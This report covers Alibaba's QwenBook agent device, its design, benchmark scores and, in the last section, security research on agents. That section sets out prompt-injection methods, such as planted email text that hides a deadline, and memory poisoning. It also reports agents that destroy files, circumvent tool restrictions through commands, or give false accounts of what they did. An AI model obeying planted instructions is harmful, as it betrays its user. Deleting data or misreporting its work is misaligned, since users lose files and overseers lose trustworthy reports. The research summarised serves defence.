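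Caixin's *Alibaba Opens Qwen Platform to Outside Developers* (2026) reported that Alibaba also opened a platform on August 10 where outsiders can build agents and connect their services to Qwen on phones, personal computers and smart glasses. If a service adapted for that platform also worked on QwenBook, its developer could justify the effort by the number of phones and PCs it would reach, even while few people owned the tablet. Caixin's report came out six weeks before the prototype appeared, and later coverage doesn't mention a link between the platform and QwenBook.

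财闻 adds that QwenBook is meant to help with work that involves several agents as well as several apps. For example, the worker's agent might request a hotel booking from a travel company's agent instead of filling in the company's web form. The two agents would need an agreed way to exchange requests and to establish who may spend money, and Alibaba hasn't described either for QwenBook.

### Work in the background

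Alibaba says the agent can run in a separate environment. A task continues when the user switches to another app, and the agent still responds when the screen is off or the machine is asleep. The separation is also useful while the machine is awake. A GUI agent that shares the user's screen moves the pointer and changes the active window, so the user can't write a letter while the agent fills in a form.

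An agent can work separately from the user on the same device. *UFO2* describes a virtual desktop that the agent uses in its own small window while the person continues on the main one. On QwenBook, a similar setup would keep files on the tablet and save the cost of a second machine. But it would use battery power, and a tablet can't run heavy programs while it is truly asleep.

Running the agent on a cloud computer avoids those limits, and Wuying already has most of what it would need. Since 2025 the unit has offered AgentBay, a service that gives developers' agents temporary machines in Alibaba's data centres. The developer's program requests a session and chooses an environment, such as a browser, a Windows or Linux desktop, or an Android phone. The agent can then run commands, handle files or operate the screen there, and the service can save files for the next session. In the Android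 environment, QwenBook's agent could use cloud versions of the apps the user has on the tablet.

Other parts of Alibaba have built related tools, a set of which Alibaba (2026) presented at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. AgentRun handles the development, deployment and operation of agents, AgentLoop traces and evaluates what they do in real time, and AgentTeams coordinates several of them. 赵 reports that at the company's forum there, Alibaba Cloud also showed sandboxes for agents, which are closed environments that limit the damage from a mistake. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an agent trained in more than 10,000 environments at once, on tasks that could run past 100 turns.

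This is strong evidence that Alibaba can run agents in the background at scale, but weaker evidence that they will work well in an office. If an agent emails a client the wrong attachment, the user can't undo it the way researchers can reset a training environment after a failure. The September descriptions of QwenBook also don't mention AgentBay, although a Wuying product would be an obvious place to use it.

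Moving a task to the cloud creates practical problems. The remote machine needs copies of the files and must be able to log in to the user's accounts. Some services treat a login from a data centre as suspicious and require a code from the user's phone, which would stop an overnight task at the first step. And if the user edits a spreadsheet on the tablet while the agent edits its copy in the cloud, the system has to merge the two versions or ask the user which to keep.

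The model also has to stay on track for hours. When Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.7-Max in May, it described the model as built for long tasks with many steps. Such tasks still need a harness that saves progress, so that the agent doesn't have to start over if it loses its connection at step 80.

### Taking over from a phone

According to 爱范儿, the user can check a task's progress, take it over or continue it from a mobile device after leaving the computer. Checking progress is the simplest of these. It requires only a short message to the phone from wherever the agent is running, and approving an email requires little more.

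Taking over from the agent requires control of its screen or at least its files. If the agent runs on a cloud computer, the phone can connect to the same machine as the tablet. Wuying has sold this service for years. If the agent runs on the tablet, the phone can reach it only while the tablet is on and connected. The agent has to stop while the person is working, then read the screen and files again before it resumes. Otherwise it may continue from a plan that the person has just changed.

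QwenBook might send workers its questions through DingTalk, which already serves more than 20 million companies and organisations, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed this. When it opened the test of its QwenWork agent in August, Alibaba announced that the agent would soon be part of DingTalk on computers and phones.

Qwen Intelligence, Alibaba's new software for phone makers, has a different purpose from QwenBook's mobile function. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, describes a package of models and ready-made agents that manufacturers can use to build assistants that work across apps. Honor is the first to use it. The phone's agent acts on the phone, whereas QwenBook's mobile function lets a person supervise work happening elsewhere. The two could work together, but Zhang doesn't present them as one system.

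### What the small model can do

Alibaba hasn't disclosed which tasks are simple enough for the prototype's local model and which need the Qwen3.8 models in the cloud.

The size of the local model sets some limits. The 8 gigabytes it would need uncompressed, or 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, hold only the model itself. While it works, a language model also keeps a record of every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size that Alibaba released in 2025, shows how large that record can become. It has 36 layers, and in each one it stores eight pairs of vectors with 128 numbers per vector for every token:

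36 × 8 × 2 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, that is about 147 kilobytes per token. The transcript of an hour-long meeting might have 12,000 tokens, which would take up 1.8 gigabytes. The model and this record together would need 3.8 gigabytes if the model is compressed and 9.8 if it isn't. On a tablet with 12 gigabytes of memory, the uncompressed version would leave about 2 gigabytes for Android and every open app, which is too little for comfortable work. Alibaba therefore almost certainly compresses the model, unless the tablet will have an unusually large amount of memory. Newer designs also shrink the record by keeping it in full for only some of the layers.

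Compression makes the model faster too. To produce each token, the processor has to read nearly all the parameters from memory. If the memory delivers 80 gigabytes a second, roughly the rate of the best phone chips, the 8-gigabyte version can produce at most 10 tokens a second and the 2-gigabyte version 40. At those speeds, a two-page report of 1,300 tokens would take the larger version over two minutes and the smaller one about half a minute. The compressed model loses some accuracy because its parameters only approximate the originals.

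A model of this size can do more than chat. Microsoft's Fara1.5 family of agents for operating web browsers includes a version with 4 billion parameters, according to WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* (2026). On QwenBook, the local model could reasonably rename files, summarise a page or turn a spoken request into a command, but writing a proposal from ten sources is better done in the cloud.

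The local model could also choose which requests to send to the cloud, but it would have to identify which ones it can handle well. It would produce quick but poor answers if it kept tasks that were too hard for it, and sending too many to the cloud would raise costs and expose more data. A simple rule, such as sending every request that involves more than one document, would be cruder but easier for the user to predict.

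### From a circled paragraph to a finished document

The following invented example uses every part of the design. One evening, a sales manager is reading a customer's email on QwenBook. The manager circles a paragraph where the customer asks for delivery three weeks early and says, "Write a one-page memo with our options. Use last month's delivery figures, and print two copies tomorrow morning." The manager then closes the machine and goes home.

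| Step | What Alibaba has described | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| The manager circles the paragraph and speaks | The agent takes the circled content as the subject of the task | The system also passes on the sender's name and the rest of the email |
| The agent looks up the customer | The system stores projects, people and past actions | A search picks out the right project and an earlier memo to use as a pattern |
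| The system chooses a model | Complex work goes to the cloud models | The local model recognises that this task is complex |
| The agent fetches the delivery figures | The OS CLI covers network storage, and Ugreen is a partner | A command can search the box by date and open the right spreadsheet |
| The manager closes the machine | The task continues in the background | It moves to a cloud computer, along with the files and logins |
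| The agent finds two sets of figures | The user can check or take over the task from a phone | The agent notices the conflict and sends a question |
| The agent writes the memo | WPS is a partner and ran on the prototype | WPS commands can apply the company's layout |
| The printer produces two copies | The OS CLI covers printers, and Deli is a partner | A task in the data centre can reach a printer in the office |

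Most of the inferences are about how the parts connect. For example, a cloud computer normally can't reach a printer on an office network directly, so a print job would have to go through the printer maker's cloud service or through the tablet. If the manager took the tablet home, the second route would fail, and the agent's finished memo wouldn't be printed by morning.

Confusing the two sets of figures is more dangerous than a missing printout because it is harder to notice. Suppose one spreadsheet lists planned deliveries and the other lists actual ones. If the agent uses the planned figures without asking, every later step can work perfectly, and the manager will still go into the meeting with a memo that gives the customer a date the factory can't meet.

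## Benchmark tests of Qwen agents on phones and computers

As far as public sources show, nobody has published a benchmark test of QwenBook, and Alibaba hasn't said which GUI agent the device uses. It could be Qwen CUA, the much smaller Qwen-UI-Agent, or Qwen3.8-Max itself, which can also read images. The scores below all come from tests on other machines.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, published by Alibaba's researchers in July 2026, describes one candidate in detail. The agent comes in versions with 4 billion, 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. The headline scores are for the 27-billion version, which is about a ninetieth the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

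The smallest version has 4 billion parameters, as many as the local model on the QwenBook prototype, but Alibaba hasn't said the two are related. Its published scores cover only how well it finds things on a screen, not whether it can finish a task. In high-resolution professional software, it located the right button or field 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the 27-billion version.

### One list of actions for clicks and commands

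Qwen-UI-Agent receives a screenshot and the output of any command or outside service it has just used. It then chooses its next actions from a single list, which includes clicking, typing, dragging, opening an app, running a text command, calling an outside service, asking the user a question and ending the task.

In the researchers' examples, the agent divides the work sensibly between clicks and commands. In one example, it had to pick a photo of a city from a folder of candidates. Opening each image would have taken many turns, so the agent wrote a short script to combine them into one sheet, then looked at the sheet.

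In the desktop tests, the agent issued about 40% of its actions in batches, with an average of 3.1 actions per batch. At that rate, 100 actions take about 73 turns, so batching cuts calls to the model by roughly a quarter. The researchers' longest example has 21 actions, which fill in an email and open the window for choosing an attachment. The batch ends there because the agent can't predict what that window will contain.

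Commands made up 40.7% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on short desktop tasks and 55.1% on long ones. It had the full Linux command line on the test machines. QwenBook's agent would have only the commands that Alibaba and its partners provide through the OS CLI. If they provide few, it won't be able to use commands as much as Qwen-UI-Agent did.

*HybridCUA* (2026) and *CUA-Master* (2026), from other research groups, describe much the same design, in which agents choose between screen actions and shell commands as they work.

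### Training on simulated machines and real phones

The researchers trained Qwen-UI-Agent in three stages. First, they used examples of successful work to train separate expert models for phones, desktops and the web, then merged them into one model. Next, they used rewards for single actions to target recurring mistakes, such as declaring a task finished before pressing "Save" or repeating a click that has no effect. Finally, the agent attempted whole tasks and learned from the results.

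That last stage used about 10,000 tasks, each with a small program that inspects the final state of the machine and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Alibaba Cloud ran the practice machines in parallel. The technical report's abstract puts their number at over 10,000 and its main text at up to 10,000. The agent attempts each task several times, and the training method compares the attempts with one another:

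advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. The researchers therefore gave most of the computing time to tasks with mixed results, but kept sampling the others in case they became useful.

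Simulated phones behave too predictably to prepare an agent for real ones, so the researchers also assembled more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. They examined why an earlier model, Qwen3.7-Plus, failed on real devices. In 24.7% of the failures, it misread the screen. Typically, it mistook the grey hint in a search box for typed text and repeatedly tried to delete it. Another 19.5% of the failures came from not finding a function deep in an app, and 18.2% came from pop-ups such as advertisements and CAPTCHAs.

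If QwenBook runs Android, as staff told IT之家, its agent will encounter many of the same apps and pop-ups as on a phone. Practice on real phones should therefore carry over fairly well, although a tablet with movable windows and a keyboard has some layouts that a phone doesn't.

### The scores from July

Two of the tests use desktop software. The research group XLANG Lab released OSWorld in 2024 and presented a repaired version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The lab and its collaborators then built a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which Alibaba's researchers call OSWorld-v2. The table compares the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen-UI-Agent with the best other model in the technical report. Claude Opus 4.8 is from Anthropic, and Seed 2.1 Pro is from ByteDance.

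| Test | What the agent has to do | Qwen-UI-Agent | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Short tasks in real desktop programs | 79.5% | Claude Opus 4.8, 83.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long desktop jobs, often across several programs | 40.0% partial progress, 13.9% fully complete | Claude Opus 4.8, 54.8% and 20.6% |
| WebArena | Tasks of several steps on working websites | 73.6% | Claude Opus 4.8, 71.9% |
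| MobileWorld | Long tasks across apps on a simulated Android phone | 82.1% | Seed 2.1 Pro, 73.2% |
| MobileWorld-Real | Everyday tasks in 104 apps on real phones in China | 92.2% | Seed 2.1 Pro, 88.7% |
| AndroidDaily | Common daily tasks on real Android phones | 97.5% | Seed 2.1 Pro, 95.2% |

The phone results are the strongest, partly because the agent had practised under similar conditions. Its simulated training phones were built on MobileWorld's environment, and its physical training phones were the same kind that the researchers used for MobileWorld-Real. The researchers kept the MobileWorld-Real tasks out of training, but the other agents probably had much less experience of these apps. The Qwen agent's lead could shrink in apps that are new to all of them.

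Scoring is also harder on a real phone, because a checking program can't look inside another company's app. Five AI judges examine the screenshots from each attempt and vote on the result. Their verdicts matched those of human experts in 92.8% of 666 cases. This agreement is high enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but a lead of 3.5 percentage points over Seed 2.1 Pro is less certain.

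Before testing the agent on WebArena, the researchers corrected wrong reference answers and faulty scoring scripts. The agent's score was not far below the human score of 78.2%. On OSWorld-Verified, the agent scored higher than humans, whose score gentic.news gives as 72.4%.

After training for screen work, the agent scored 50.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from its base model's 41.1%. But its score on QwenClawBench, which uses tasks for OpenClaw, fell from 48.5% to 44.2%. The drop matters a little for QwenBook because Wuying reportedly planned its devices around an architecture similar to OpenClaw's.

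### Two-minute tasks and two-hour tasks

For an office machine, results on long desktop tasks matter more than any others. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and people might buy a second computer to hand over that kind of work. Few would buy one for tasks like those in the original OSWorld, which take a person a median of about two minutes.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to complete an expense claim by following a PDF guide, working through an outdated reimbursement website, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and bank records. It also needs an employee detail that appears only in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. This task is much more like the sales manager's delivery memo than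 any task in the shorter test.

The benchmark scores each task on an average of about 27 checkpoints. Partial progress is the share of points the agent earns, and a task counts as complete only if the agent gets everything right. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 40.0% on partial progress but completed only 15 of the 108 tasks (13.9%).

Partial progress is more useful when the user can see what is missing. A report with two blank sections saves time because the user can fill them in. An expense claim with a wrong amount may earn most of the points on a benchmark, but the finance department will send it back, and finding the error could take as long as preparing the claim.

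According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the leading agents of June 2026 could handle clicking and coding, but they failed because they lost track of the user's conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. QwenBook's stored record of projects and people might help an agent keep track of the user's conditions if its search finds the right entries, but nobody has tested whether it does.

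The desktop tests ran on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as LibreOffice. Their tasks are closer to QwenBook's intended work than those in the phone tests, but the phone tests use software more like QwenBook's. A test of long office tasks on an Android tablet would provide the best evidence, but none has been published.

### The Qwen3.8 models, Qwen4-Max and their rivals

Qwen3.8-Max, the larger of the prototype's cloud models, scored 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Tabbit's summary of Alibaba's release notes. Alibaba also reported scores of 74.8 on CoWorkBench and 67.7 on WorkSpaceBench, which, judging by their names, test workplace tasks.

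That puts Qwen3.8-Max close to the top of OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking from August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first with 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The remaining gap of four points is about 15 short tasks, so the test no longer separates the best agents very well.

Scores differ more on long tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, listed these OSWorld 2.0 results in late November 2026. The last row comes from Alibaba's July tests.

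| System | Partial progress | Fully complete | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and scoring |
| Sai (Simular) | 73.0% | 28.3% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72.6% | Not listed | A subset of the tasks |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 52.3% | 19.4% | Benchmark version not given |
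| Qwen-UI-Agent (Alibaba) | 40.0% | 13.9% | July 2026 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is the closest match on the list to the prototype's faster cloud model. Reports on QwenBook call that model Qwen3.8-Flash, so the score may be for a different version. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 21 tasks, up from three (2.8%) for Qwen3.7-Plus, from May.

The test conditions differ too much for small gaps between scores to mean anything. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), as of September the benchmark's makers had not updated their official ranking since June 25. Later results come from tests with various harnesses and versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's partial progress score rose from 49.3% to 54.8% when it could use batched actions. The 20-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is probably too big for such differences to explain. But "Flash" is the cheaper model in its family,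 and Qwen3.8-Max, which Steel.dev's list doesn't include, would be a fairer comparison.

The list doesn't include Qwen4-Max either, which Alibaba released in preview on November 11. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026) reports that Alibaba presented the model as suitable for professional office work and operating software. 박's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that it came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 led the other 12.

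On Work360, Alibaba's in-house test of work tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) reports that the new model also scored nine points higher on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, while the cost of running the same tests fell by about 67%. If Alibaba puts Qwen4-Max into QwenBook, it is safer to expect lower running costs than any particular success rate on long office tasks.

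### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nothing corrects a mistake, an agent completes all *n* steps of a task with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows this probability for 30 steps (about the average in the original OSWorld), 100 steps, and 318 steps (the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made per task in OSWorld 2.0).

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
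|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

An agent that makes one fatal mistake per hundred steps looks competent in a short demonstration but fails nearly all of the longest tasks. To complete 90% of tasks with 318 steps, it could make only about one fatal mistake per 3,000 steps.

Qwen-UI-Agent's scores only partly fit this pattern. If it needed about 30 steps per task on OSWorld-Verified, its 79.5% success rate implies a reliability of about 99.2% per step. At the same reliability, it would complete about 35% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where it averaged 136 steps, but it completed 13.9%. Each step must also be harder in long tasks, probably because the agent has more to remember and more chances to overlook something it read an hour earlier.

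The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it corrects half of its errors, the chance is 61%.

Training can teach this habit. In one example from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the agent had to add a chart to a document. Before the last stage of training, it ran a script that counted the charts, found one and stopped, but the chart was empty. After that stage, it reopened the file, found that a leftover copy of the program would overwrite the chart, closed that copy and confirmed that the chart was visible. Across the OSWorld tasks, the share of attempts with at least one check rose by 14.7%, and the share of supposedly successful attempts that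 had failed dropped by 11.2%.

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors, which leaves plenty of room for more checking. A harness can also require checks that the model may not start on its own, such as making the agent read a finished document back before attaching it to an email. Batching actions makes checking somewhat harder, because a mistake early in a batch of 21 goes unnoticed until the batch ends.

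An agent can miss some of its own errors no matter how often it checks its work. If it misunderstood which spreadsheet holds the actual deliveries, it will probably check its memo against the wrong spreadsheet again and find no discrepancy. Other errors can't be undone, like an email to the wrong client. A person has to catch both kinds, preferably before the task ends. 一水 describes Live Delivery, a function launched with Qwen4-Max, in which the agent hands over a usable version early and keeps improving it while the user can change its direction. That would suit a report the user is waiting for, but it's less help for a task that runs overnight, when nobody is watching.

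### What the tests leave out

Benchmark designers have to supply the files. OSWorld 2.0 builds each task around an invented user and keeps names, dates and amounts consistent across files and accounts, except where a conflict is part of the task. A real worker's folders contain unplanned conflicts, such as three price lists called "final." The agent also has to work out which old files matter, which is easier in a benchmark with a few dozen relevant documents than in ten years of mail.

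The benchmarks cover some Chinese office software. OSWorld 2.0 includes WPS, and MobileWorld-Real covers productivity apps along with shopping, payments and social media. But a typical office in China might need WPS, DingTalk and its own approval system for a single task, and an agent that scores well on each type of program could still fail when it has to use them together.

The tests also include some interruptions, such as new messages sent while the agent is working in OSWorld 2.0 and pop-ups that occur naturally on real phones. However, the MobileWorld-Real success rate excludes attempts that failed because of an expired login, a CAPTCHA or a network fault. This exclusion is fair to the model, though users would still consider those attempts failures.

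QwenBook's agent would face another kind of interruption if a task moved to a cloud computer when the user closed the tablet. In one example of a similar transfer, Alibaba's researchers show Qwen-UI-Agent turning receipt photos from a phone into an expense spreadsheet on a computer. The researchers give no success rate for such transfers.

Success rates don't account for cost either. Steel.dev estimates that running all of OSWorld 2.0 cost about $412 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $2,750 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or $3.80 and $25 per attempted task. The gap is much smaller per completed task, about $137 against $196, because Qwen3.7-Plus completed only three tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14. These figures don't include the time spent checking the agents' work.

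Delay is also a major obstacle to practical use, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is less than half the time a person typically takes. That wait doesn't matter to a worker who leaves the agent running at the end of the day, but someone who needs a report for a three o'clock meeting has to start the agent early enough to read the result and, if it's wrong, do the work by hand.

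## Security experiments on agents with access to a whole device

Alibaba wants QwenBook's agent to read what is on the screen, maintain a lasting record of the user's projects, contacts and past actions, and keep working while the user is away. These abilities help with office work, but they also increase the damage the agent could do if someone tricked it or it made a mistake. As far as public sources show, nobody has published a security test of QwenBook. The experiments below used other agents, some running Qwen models.

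### A sentence planted in an email

Suppose a worker asks an agent to summarise an email from a supplier. Under the price list, the supplier has asked AI assistants to mention that the company recently won an award. The agent includes the award in its summary, although the worker never asked about awards. The supplier's request is a prompt injection, text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user.

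The mistake can happen because the harness gives the model both the worker's request and the email as text. The harness can label the email as outside material, and developers can train models to respect the label. But models still can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data, as Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *RedTeamCUA*.

A chatbot without tools that reads planted text will usually do no worse than write a bad summary, but an agent can also act on the text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

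QwenBook's design would expose the agent to more planted instructions and let them do more harm. An agent that reads the screen takes in text from many strangers, in web pages, shared documents and chat messages. The stored record contains information worth stealing, and a planted instruction can also end up in it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the open-source agent, explains that a false entry in an agent's memory can influence later tasks long after the original message has gone, which makes the cause hard to trace.

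*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) measured this effect on a live OpenClaw installation, using 12 attack scenarios and four models. On average, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time at first, and 64% to 74% of the time after the researchers tampered with the agent's stored skills, identity or knowledge. None of the models was from Alibaba, but the result matters for QwenBook if its design resembles OpenClaw's, as reports of Wuying's plans suggest.

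When the user is away, no one is left to stop the agent from making a mistake. Someone watching the screen might notice the agent attaching the wrong file and stop it, but overnight the agent could send the file hours before anyone looks.

### Attacks on agents that work through the screen

Liao and colleagues built a test environment from a virtual Ubuntu computer and copies of three kinds of website: a file-sharing service, a forum and a workplace chat. They combined 9 ordinary tasks, such as installing a program by following instructions found online, with 24 harmful goals, such as leaking or deleting files. Four variations in wording brought the total to 864 cases. The attacker could write only where a site's ordinary users can, for example in a comment or a shared file.

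In the main test, each agent started on the page with the planted text, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 42.9% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator, which had its own safety checks.

The researchers also ran 50 high-risk cases from start to finish, so the agent had to find the page itself. Attacks succeeded in half of these cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often failed to reach the planted text. They succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which is more capable and rarely failed to reach it. The rate fell to 50% against Opus 4.6 because it recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 cases. An agent that gets better at using a computer can therefore become easier to exploit unless it also gets better at resisting attacks.

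In August 2026, Qwen published results on the same benchmark for Qwen CUA, one of the agents Alibaba could use in QwenBook. The last column covers attacks through the file-sharing service.

| Model | User's tasks completed | Successful attacks, all sites | Successful attacks, file sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 70.5% | 36.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen CUA | 74.0% | 16.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 15.6% | 37.2% |
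| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Qwen CUA as against Qwen3.7. More than a quarter of attacks on Qwen CUA still worked in the file-sharing tests, which are probably the most relevant to an office machine. In the workplace chat, only 7.6% of attacks worked, but Qwen CUA completed just 32.6% of the user's own tasks there. Qwen warns that an agent can score well on security simply because it fails to carry out the attacker's instructions. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen3.8-Flash, the prototype's cloud models.

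Claude Opus 4.8's result suggests that better training or safeguards can stop nearly all attacks of a familiar kind. But Liao and colleagues used one general pattern for their planted text, and real attackers can invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues tested this with a public competition that offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 8 of which involved operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it.

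Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than those in *RedTeamCUA* partly because they include every participant's failed experiments. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 200 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a stranger emailing a QwenBook user would have to guess.

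The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Of these, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, the worst result, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The collection included attacks that participants had developed on Qwen3 VL, and Alibaba has since released much newer models, so the 53% figure is a poor estimate for QwenBook. The results still show that the choice of model can greatly affect security.

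### Attacks through files and commands

Using text commands instead of clicks wouldn't protect QwenBook's agent from prompt injection, because it would still have to read the files it opens and the output of its commands. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that worked entirely through a command line, using 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios. They planted text in file names, documents, settings, command output and archives.

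Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The models included Qwen3-4B, which has as many parameters as the small model on the QwenBook prototype, and several others that were old by 2026. No model openly refused in more than 1% of its runs.

Studies differ on how much a warning in the agent's instructions helps. Nguyen and colleagues used stricter instructions to cut the success rate of a set of especially successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did worse at their ordinary work. Liao and colleagues told agents to watch for injections and stick to the user's request, but attacks on two agents still succeeded in about half of the high-risk cases. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a study of attacks that hide their effects from the user, found that such instructions worked inconsistently across four models.

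Detectors, separate programs that scan incoming text for attacks, have had equally mixed results. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, a detector cut the success rate of attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 12.4%. The best detector that Liao and colleagues added to their agents caught only 30% of the planted instructions, and in *INFUSE* attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time with detectors in place. A detector probably works best on attacks that resemble those its developers anticipated, so Alibaba would have to test one on the mail, documents and web pages that QwenBook's users open.

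### Harm without an attacker

An agent can delete a folder without being attacked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and the rest described weaknesses.

In 130 of the 290 reports, the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. Prompt injection was involved in only 21. One agent deleted files its user had asked it to archive. Another tried to remove a file named `~`, a symbol that also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead.

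Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved losses that the user couldn't fully recover, and only 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. Users therefore can't rely on the agent to tell them whether everything went well.

People rarely publish reports about tasks that went smoothly, so the collection can't show how often agents cause harm. It also covers files, whereas an office agent could do as much damage by sending a message to the wrong person. But QwenBook's agent would need access to files too, and its users may be less likely than programmers to keep earlier versions of their work.

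*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies a narrower problem, in which an agent deliberately pursues something harmful that neither the user nor anyone else asked for. The deleted home directory wouldn't count, because it was an accident, but an agent that decided to erase the user's backups to free up space probably would. Better handling of symbols and file names would prevent the accident, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deciding to erase backups.

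### What safeguards cost and how well they work

The most familiar safeguard is to ask the user before a sensitive action. Liao and colleagues tested Operator both with its checks and with a simulated user who approved everything. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time with the checks and 30.9% without them. The lower rate depends on the user correctly refusing every time, so the rate for a busy office worker would probably fall between the two.

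In the 50 start-to-finish cases, the checks reduced successful attacks from 21 to 5. Operator's injection detector stopped 30 cases, while ordinary requests for permission stopped only 3. Much of the protection came from specific warnings that something was wrong, which users are more likely to take seriously than frequent routine requests.

Frequent approval requests also tire users. Zhong and colleagues describe users who approve everything without reading it or turn the requests off. On QwenBook, a request at midnight could hold up a task until morning unless the user answered it from a phone. Alibaba's other products handle this differently. According to Qwen's notes, its programming agent, Qwen Code, asks for confirmation once, the first time it controls the computer. An internal browser extension based on Qwen CUA asks before each consequential step, such as those in buying a cloud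 server.

Separate permissions for each application can prevent some harm without asking the user to approve each action. An agent that may read mail but not send it can't forward a contract, even if it follows a planted instruction to do so. But the user has to decide in advance what each task needs, and many useful tasks need permission to do both. The limits also have to cover every route to the same data. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents could use text commands to get around rules that applied only to their built-in file tools. Alibaba could avoid this more easily than the maker of an ordinary app, because an operating system can enforce the same rule on clicks and commands.

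An isolated environment, such as a temporary cloud computer, limits what an agent can reach. On its Hugging Face page for Qwen CUA, the research group XLANG Lab recommends disposable environments without logged-in accounts, secrets or private data. That is sound advice for research, but an office agent without a mailbox or private documents would be of little use. QwenBook could give each task only the files and accounts it needs, which would protect everything else.

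Isolation can also interfere with legitimate work. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the restrictions didn't fit the task. Some restrictions blocked programs that needed files elsewhere on the computer. Repeated offers to run commands without protection also encouraged users to turn isolation off.

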